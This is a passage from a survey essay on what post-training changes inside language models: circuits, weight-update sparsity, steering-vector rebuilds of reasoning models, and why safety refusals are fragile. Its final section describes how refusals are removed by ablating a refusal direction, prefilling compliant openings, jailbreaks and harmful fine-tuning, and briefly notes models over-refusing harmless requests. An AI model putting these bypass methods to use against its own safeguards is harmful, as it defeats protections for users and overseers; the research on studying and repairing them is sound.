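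The team had written pass or fail rules for many of its tests, and the results failed 13 of them. One rule required the swap in the middle layers to have more than twice the effect of any control swap. Tülu failed it because swapping either of two random sets of layers moved 63 to 74 percent of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. In a second round, the team tested 20 new random sets for each model that avoided the circuit's layers, and all of them moved less than 30 percent. This is fairly convincing evidence that the circuit's region matters, but the team noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions it used for testing. Also, the only record of when the team wrote the rules is its own project log.

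The circuit matters much less when models write free-form answers. Patching it in that setting undid 16 percent of the caving in Gemma 2 2B and 7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, which was barely better than patching random heads. The one RL test at 70 billion parameters showed no change in the effect of hints, but RL had changed that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, relative to their size, so the test is weak evidence about what heavier RL would do to a large model.

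### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found much less stability. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a sentence and choosing the right gendered pronoun. During training they repeatedly mapped the circuit for the task by measuring how much the output changed when they intervened on each connection between components. They then summed the differences over all connections:

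circuit distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|,

where I is the effect of one connection. The distance grew substantially during fine-tuning. It grew more for connections involving attention than for those involving the blocks thought to store factual knowledge.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that training built a new circuit. If an old connection doubles in strength from 1 to 2, it adds as much to the sum as a new connection with a strength of 1. When the team mapped circuits from two random subsets of the same data, the rankings of attention connections also agreed less well than those of the other blocks, so some of the apparent change in attention could come from noise in the mapping method.

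Better evidence comes from the team's experiments that restricted which components could change during fine-tuning. On the arithmetic task, training only the 800 components that had mattered most before fine-tuning worked about as well as training 800 random ones. Training only the components that mattered after an ordinary fine-tuning run worked clearly better. The components that mattered before fine-tuning were therefore a poor guide to which ones needed to change.

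Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that this problem should be worst for new tasks, because a model that can't yet do a task has no circuit for it. They propose fine-tuning briefly on 1 percent of the data and extrapolating from the direction in which the weights start to move. A similar approach might help safety researchers predict which parts of a model a dangerous fine-tuning run would use.

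However, Chen, Chen and colleagues report that circuits also moved when the model already had 100 percent accuracy before fine-tuning. Training had no missing ability to add there, so the same ability must have come to rely on somewhat different parts. Movement alone is therefore poor evidence of a new ability, but it still conflicts with the strong form of the regulation account, which predicts that the model uses the same circuits before and after training.

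These results only partly conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, because the two studies trained models differently and measured different things. Gupta and colleagues studied a side effect of training and tested whether a few important heads still mattered. Chen and colleagues trained directly on each task for ten passes through the data and counted changes in every connection. A circuit could keep its most important heads while many weaker connections changed. Anyone who monitors a model by watching a known circuit should still check after each round of training that the circuit does the same job.

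### Stable activations, different features

Activations can look nearly unchanged after fine-tuning while the features in them differ. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, grade-school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. For all four tasks, the activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those of the starting model. A sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model showed a much larger change. In layer 22, the similarity of the features was 0.557 after training on 2,000 logical inference examples, and about 0.71 for both mathematics and refusals.

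Even with a cosine similarity of 0.96, many features could have changed, particularly those that were close to switching on or off. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28 percent as long as the whole new activation.

An autoencoder trained on one model's activations may represent another model's less accurately. I therefore think Chopra goes too far in treating the fall in feature similarity as a real change in what the model represents on the grounds that the autoencoder stayed fixed. Experimenters could check this by randomly changing the original activations by the same amount as fine-tuning did and measuring how much the features change. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning and how much from the autoencoder's inaccuracy.

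Chopra also reports that refusal training affects early layers unusually strongly, citing 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. These counts are close to meaningless because the method lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the similarity measure, refusal training, like the other tasks, changed the features in layer 22 more than those in layer 7.

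The experiment still gives a reason not to treat similar activations as proof that little has changed. But it covers only one small model, which had already learned to follow instructions.

### How much the weights change

The most direct comparison is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten published models trained with RL or preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged by this measure, even after more than 8,000 steps of RL directly following pretraining. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

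The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. The changes also had almost full rank, meaning they acted in nearly as many independent directions as each weight matrix allows. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better on average than the models from the first runs, and more than 90 percent of their weights were identical to those models' weights.

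Much of this pattern depends on how computers store the weights, so it may not show that RL adjusts a small, special part of the network. Most models use a format called bf16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes any change of less than 0.00006 to a stored weight of that size. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the general rule that rounding removes any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight.

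Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights so that these small changes aren't lost. Seven steps of 0.00001 in the same direction can then add up to a visible change in the stored weights, although each step alone would vanish. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that in one RL run that kept such a copy, more than 99.4 percent of the stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

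*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the changes again with a test designed for bf16. RL left between 36 and 92 percent of the weights unchanged, depending on the model. The lowest figures came from the two versions of ProRL, the unusually long RL run. When the team raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to change the stored values.

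Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights RL changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. They argue that the structure left by pretraining steers RL toward certain weights and away from the strongest directions in each weight matrix. SFT tends to alter those strong directions, which is some evidence that RL disturbs the pretrained structure less than SFT does.

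The number of weights that change depends at least as much on the training data as on the choice between RL and SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed more than 92 percent of the weights when the responses were unlike the model's own. SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only 9 percent. Updates may therefore be sparse mainly because the training examples were close to what the model already wrote.

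### Why a small update can still change the machinery

Even a sparse update to a large model changes enough weights to leave plenty of room for new circuits. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights of Tülu 3 8B unchanged and changed the other 1.5 billion or so. The grammar-trained networks in Jain and colleagues' experiments learned several tasks with only about 3 million weights in total.

Small changes to individual weights can also have large combined effects. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1, with weights of 0.02 whose signs are unrelated to the inputs. The total is typically about 1.3 above or below zero. If training shifts every weight by just 1 percent, in whichever direction increases the total for this input, the total rises by about 0.8. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, RL changed the weights of Tülu 3 8B by less than 0.1 percent of their overall size,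 but this still raised the effect of hints by 4.5 to 7.5 points.

The same caution applies to low-rank updates. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, adds a low-rank change to each weight matrix it trains. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even a rank-1 change can match full training in RL. Such a change replaces a matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two vectors contain only 8,192 numbers in total, but the change may alter all 16.8 million entries. The layer now adds the vector a to its output in proportion to how strongly b is present in its input. This could strengthen a weak connection already in the base model or add a connection it lacked, and the rank of the update doesn't show which happened.

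The largest changes are not always the most useful. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both the weights and the activations changed most in the last layers. But training only the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B with LoRA gave a score of 37.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with about 28 percent for LoRA in every layer. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers gave worse results.

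A large weight update doesn't prove that the machinery changed either. Zhu and colleagues rotated the coordinates inside a model in a way that altered its weights but not its outputs. Simply subtracting one set of weights from the other would make the rotated model look heavily changed.

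## Rebuilding a post-trained model from its base model

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows what changed, but not which changes account for the improvement. Researchers can test this by starting with the base model, adding something small, such as a prompt, a few steering vectors or a slight change to the weights, and measuring how much of the trained model's performance returns. The usual measure is the share of the gap recovered:

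recovery = (rebuilt − base) / (trained − base),

where each term is a test score. If the base model scores 40, the trained model 80 and the rebuilt model 70, recovery is 75 percent.

If a small addition to the base model closes most of the gap with the post-trained model, the base model already had most of the abilities the task needs, and post-training mainly changed when the model uses them. This inference holds only if the addition is too small to carry the ability. A control signal that dictated every token would recover 100 percent of the gap from any base model, even an untrained one. Low recovery is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have chosen a poor addition.

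### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach a model an assistant's format. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. On 300 test prompts, people judged its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65 percent of the time. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to handle a harmful request, but the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

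*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) presents URIAL, a method that requires no training. It puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges before the user's question. With this prompt, strong base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their developers' own post-trained versions on a set of 1,000 instructions. A follow-up study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL still falls short of instruction fine-tuning on the benchmark MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models.

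Lin and colleagues also had Llama 2's chat version write answers, and checked how the base model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Many of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "However" and "sorry". But these percentages count every token equally, even though a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

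### Style and ability

People may prefer an answer because it is well written, even if it is wrong. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's responses picked up its confident, well-organized style but were less accurate about facts than ChatGPT.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used Zhou and colleagues' data to demonstrate the problem. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on those 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it chose the first copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the second's 0.24 percent. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 mathematics examples, while reasoning errors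 kept falling with more examples.

This is good evidence against the claim that any small set of well-written examples is enough. It doesn't show that the later examples taught new reasoning, because they may instead have made existing reasoning more reliable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information a model needs depends on the target score. An addition of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the OLMo 3 32B base model from below 30 percent to 72.2 percent on GSM8K. The last part of the gain can require far more information. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving until the addition reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, although an undiscovered shorter addition might work as well.

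In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from ability by changing only the output layer, which turns a model's final activations into token probabilities. A new output layer can make a model prefer different words, but it can't change the computation in earlier layers. They trained the output layers of the Llama 2 7B and 13B base models to imitate the chat versions. This eliminated unsafe answers on a set of harmful questions, just as full post-training had. On average, it recovered 58 percent of the gain from post-training in mathematics and 78 percent in truthfulness.

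In one example, the modified base model set out a shopping problem step by step, much as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of deeper knowledge, which the output layer can't supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to treat only the output layer as superficial, and found other small additions that did better in mathematics. The missing 42 percent is therefore weak evidence that post-training creates new mechanisms in the model. The safety result is stronger evidence that post-training changes when a model uses its abilities, because these models stopped giving unsafe answers without any change to their inner layers.

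### Adding reasoning to a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt models trained to reason at length. They distinguish reasoning behaviours, such as breaking a problem down or checking a result, from when the model uses them. If the base model already has the behaviours, getting it to use them at the right times should recover most of the gain from reasoning training.

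They first made a list of behaviours for each reasoning model. The model answered about 12,000 questions from many subjects, and they averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. Each autoencoder had only 5 to 15 features, with at most three active in any sentence, so each feature had to stand for a broad kind of step. Another language model named the features, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers". A person independently named 15 of the features, and 14 of those names at least partly matched the language model's labels.

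Next, they made a steering vector in the base model for each behaviour. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's answers and marked the tokens that it would not have chosen. The reasoning model's activations indicated which behaviour was under way at each of these points. They then adjusted the vector for that behaviour so that adding it made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. The steered activations are

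h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c,

where h is the base model's activations at one layer, c is the behaviour and v_c is its vector. A small network, trained along with the vectors, sets the strength α.

The hybrid model combines these parts. At each step, the base model and the reasoning model both predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the most active behaviour from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model then chooses a token with that behaviour's vector added. In the models trained with RL, this steering affected only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens.

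One pair consisted of the base model Qwen2.5 32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B (ORZ-32B), a reasoning model that another team had trained from it with RL. On GSM8K, the base model scored 69.5 percent, the hybrid 95.5 and ORZ-32B 97.2. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 points of the 27.7-point gap, or about 94 percent. Across four such pairs, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76 percent. It was lower for larger models on harder problems. The 7B and 32B hybrids recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the gap on the two sets of competition-style problems.

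Control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B pairs tested whether each part of the method was necessary. The full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap in both pairs. With random vectors of the same length, recovery was −28 percent for the smaller model and −13 percent for the larger, meaning that steering made both worse than the base model. Choosing the behaviour at random gave 20 to 28 percent. Steering at random positions gave −8 percent for the smaller model and 28 percent for the larger. These results rule out that just any disturbance of the activations would help, and they show that timing matters, though less in the larger model.

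### RL and distillation

The same method recovered much less of the gain from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent, but their results average 11 percent only if they include QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT on reasoning examples and then RL. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8.5 percent. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B.

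| Reasoning model | Training | Base, GSM8K | Hybrid, GSM8K | Trained, GSM8K | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches or substantially changes the behaviours themselves. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns from a teacher that may reason differently from the base model.

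In an earlier version of the paper, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reported recovering up to 91 percent of the gap. They concluded more generally that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and that post-training teaches them when to use these mechanisms. In the 2026 version, they test more models and limit this conclusion to RL.

The evidence about distillation is weaker than the evidence about RL. With ORZ-32B's vectors and timing, the Qwen base model reached 95.5 percent on GSM8K, which would close 93 percent of the gap to R1-Distill-32B. The base model therefore had the ability to solve nearly all of these problems, but the distilled model's vectors did not elicit that ability. The distilled model may solve the same problems by a different method, in which case distillation changed the mechanism without adding much to the problems the model can solve.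 The vectors may also have been poor, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

The results for the smaller models don't settle the question, because the post-training gains to be recovered differed so much. On MATH500, RL raised the 0.5B model's score by only 9 points, while distillation raised an 8B Llama model's by 62.

### How much a better prompt would recover

Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model only a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the prompt's wording. They told the reasoning models, but not the base model, to reason step by step. This difference in prompting makes the base model look worse than it is. The developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives much higher GSM8K scores for the same base models.

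| Model size | Base, Venhoff and colleagues | Base, Qwen's report | Hybrid | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.0 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 47.0 |
| 1.5B | 51.9 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| 7B | 71.5 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| 32B | 69.5 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 97.2 |

Qwen's tests used different prompts and grading, so the comparison is rough. But for the two smallest models, the steered base model scored about as well as the base model alone did in Qwen's ordinary test. If Qwen's figure is used as the base model's score, the 32B hybrid recovers about 60 percent of the gap on GSM8K instead of 94 percent.

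If a prompt can produce much of the gain, that further supports elicitation but weakens the case that RL taught the model sophisticated timing. The objection is weaker on harder problems. Qwen reports 57.7 percent for the 32B base model on MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes, and Venhoff and colleagues measured 61.1 percent on MATH500. Steering raised that to 81.8 percent, and a low starting score doesn't explain the gain.

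### Borrowing choices from the trained model

The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model, which runs at every token, determines when the vectors are applied, and provided the answers used to fit them. A handful of vectors, used intermittently, could in principle carry enough information to dictate correct answers, though Venhoff and colleagues argue otherwise. If an answer has 60 steered tokens and there are 15 vectors, the choice of vectors could convey more than 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only 10. The hybrid probably doesn't work this way, because nothing in the training encourages the vectors to encode answers, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't rule it out.

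In a more direct form of borrowing, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to replace about 8 percent of the tokens written by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. With these replacements, the small model recovered most of the large model's reasoning performance and beat its own post-trained version. This does not show that the small model already had the large model's abilities, because a few well-chosen tokens from the large model can supply much of the reasoning.

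Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to separate the kinds of help that borrowed tokens provide. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 AIME problems. Using the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 percent of the time, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4 percent, which was 90.5 percent of RL's gain. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, was enough on its own to raise accuracy to 13.2 percent.

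So one word recovered about a third of the gain, which is a clear case of elicitation. The later choices were harder to replace. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's first choice at each point of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7 percent. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either. The RL model's later choices depended on the particular problem, and this experiment can't show whether the base model could have made them itself.

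Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report that replacing 1 to 4 percent of a base model's tokens with the RL model's choices matches the RL model's accuracy exactly. But they removed all randomness and made the replacement at essentially every disagreement, so the procedure just reproduces the RL model's own answer. Two other findings are more informative. Where the models disagreed, the RL model's choice was among the base model's top five at least 97 percent of the time. They also trained base models without RL, using the models' own right and wrong answers to a few dozen problems and changing their preferences only at tokens where they were uncertain. These models matched or exceeded full RL on mathematics benchmarks. This method uses no choices from a stronger model and needs only a check of the final answers.

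### Training only the control signal

The most direct way to avoid borrowing is to train the steering vectors themselves with RL. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained this way match full RL on standard mathematics benchmarks. The vectors are fixed after training, so they can't carry hints about a particular problem, and the model has to work out for itself what to do at each step. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard steering vectors as strengthening existing computations, not adding new ones. Together with the method of Akgül and colleagues, this work provides better evidence than the hybrid does that RL gains in mathematics come mostly from control.

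*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar result in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It froze the model's weights and trained only steering vectors with RL, and these vectors gave larger gains than full RL training had. It also tested how well steering vectors and a LoRA adapter of the same size could reproduce a fine-tuned model. The adapter did detectably better than the vectors when the model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, but not when it had gone through RL. This result supports Venhoff and colleagues' contrast, using a different method and a different kind of model.

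The language experiments still mainly cover math problems a model can solve in a single response. They don't test the tool-use tasks where RL seems to extend what a model can do.

### Rank-1 adapters

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) obtained high recovery with distillation, using a small weight change instead of steering. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, changing all the weights in one and training only a rank-1 LoRA adapter in the other. The adapter has less than 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters as the model.

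| Benchmark | Before | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that keeping only a rank-1 part of the RL weight update recovered the reasoning gains.

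Ward and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms, because the experiments differ. Their starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and they used only 1,000 examples. They expect that models trained on larger datasets contain circuits that theirs lacks. Their adapter is also only 0.03 percent of the size of the 32-billion-parameter model, but that is still nearly 10 million parameters, which leaves room for new circuits.

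The adapter's low rank does not show that training changed only when the model uses its abilities. Ward and colleagues found that the adapter's directions responded to recognizable features, such as mathematical symbols and the word "Wait", but their attempts to steer with these directions were inconclusive. Removing the adapter from the blocks that process each position separately did far more damage than removing it from the attention heads, so the gain came from more than a change in where the model attends.

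A fairer comparison would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with RL and the other with distillation, until they reached the same score. It would then try to rebuild each trained model from the base model, once with steering vectors and once with a rank-1 adapter. If the adapter worked for both but the vectors worked only for the RL-trained model, distillation would have made a small change that affects more than when the model uses its existing behaviours.

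## How easily safety training is undone

A few steering vectors can bring out much of a base model's skill at mathematics. A similarly small change can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does so by accident. Training a model to refuse mostly changes when it uses its abilities, not the abilities themselves. This is the usual explanation for why refusals are so fragile, but it doesn't fully account for it.

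### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared how 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, process harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model answered many harmful requests that it normally refused, and its other abilities hardly changed. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

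*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

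Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied three models and 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear questions and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse harmless and harmful requests alike, with differences mainly in how it worded the refusal. When the team removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the unclear or impossible requests. Refusal therefore seems to have a shared core and some more specialized parts. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models already refuse some requests, which suggests that safety training strengthens a tendency that models acquire in pretraining.

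The single-direction account of refusal fits reasoning models less well. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts in four such models, and then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed more often than answers to the same prompt in general, so the chain at least partly determines whether the model refuses. One distilled model consistently refused after one opening sentence and consistently complied after another with nearly the same meaning. Removing a refusal direction worked less reliably than in chat models, and typically reduced the model's performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent.

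### The first few words of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. They tested Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat version began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but only to 2.1 percent when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so safety training could get most of its effect just by teaching the model to begin with an apology.

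The team then measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer and found that it was large for the first few tokens and small afterward. So once a response has begun by complying, the chat model continues much as the base model would. As the team gave the chat models more of a harmful answer, the models went from almost never completing it to completing it more than half the time.

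Part of the explanation is that training has little to correct in later tokens. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1 percent, and each later word 90 percent once the refusal has begun. The loss on a word with probability p is −ln p, so it is 4.6 for the first word and 0.11 for each later one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this argument for SFT and DPO. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens also influence every later prediction, which further strengthens their training signal. RL has a related problem, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-written harmful answer that could be penalized.

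### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning intended to undo safety training works quickly. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates. Developers who adapt a model for customer service or coding can also weaken its refusals without intending to.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra refusal training until neither answered any of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions by updating all the weights, using LoRA, or using ASAM, a method that seeks weights whose performance is less sensitive to small changes. The table gives percentages for the models trained on 10,000 refusal examples. The exam is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

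| Model and method | Harmful answers, 100 examples | Harmful answers, 5,000 examples | Exam before | Exam, 100 examples | Exam, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama, LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama, ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, all weights | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
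| Qwen, ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 62.8 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are much more fragile than general ability. Their conclusion fits the LoRA results for Llama, where harmful answers rose to 31 percent and the exam score didn't change. It fits the full fine-tuning results for Llama less well, since training on 100 examples removed about 40 percent of the model's advantage over guessing on the exam.

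They attribute the fragility to routing, meaning the late computation that turns a representation of harm into a refusal. Two of their arguments are weaker than they look. First, they found that sensitivity to weight changes in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. But they calculated sensitivity from the gradient on a fixed refusal text, which tends to grow whenever the refusal becomes less likely, whatever the cause. Second, they restored 96.9 percent of the model's preference for refusing by copying in the last layer's activations from before fine-tuning. The model computes its next word directly from those activations, so the copy would restore most of the preference even if the damage had started in much earlier layers.

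Their evidence that refusals are easy to repair is more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example runs. Starting the response with a refusal also helped, but this is weak evidence that the earlier safety training survived, because it works even on base models that never had safety training.

Training on mathematics can also weaken refusals. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on grade-school problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from almost nothing to 14 points. When the models only had to copy text from the same problems, the average rate didn't change. Solutions rewritten to cut corners, for instance by confirming a first guess without checking it, raised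 harmful answers in all eight models, while solutions of similar length without these habits lowered them in five. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on grade-school mathematics.

Not every study finds lasting damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error, because models trained to answer with a single letter did the same for unsafe requests, and the automated judge often marked those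 replies as unsafe. Harmful-answer rates are therefore hard to trust when fine-tuning has also damaged general ability, as it did in Guo and colleagues' longest Llama run.

### A pull back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation: a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more data. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

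Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A good predictor can store a text in few bits, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The expected length of a text is therefore

L = E[Σ −log₂ p(xₖ | x₀, …, xₖ₋₁)],

which is also what pretraining minimizes, apart from the units. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one together, it saves more bits by fitting the huge one well.

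Now let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be measures of how well the model compresses the first two. The main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

The Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As fine-tuning data are added, the fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

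F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ).

In the spring analogy, dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence corresponds to the amount of stretch. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the safety set, the model moves about 1,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't revisit the earlier data, so the learning rate and the order of training matter as well as the amount of data. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

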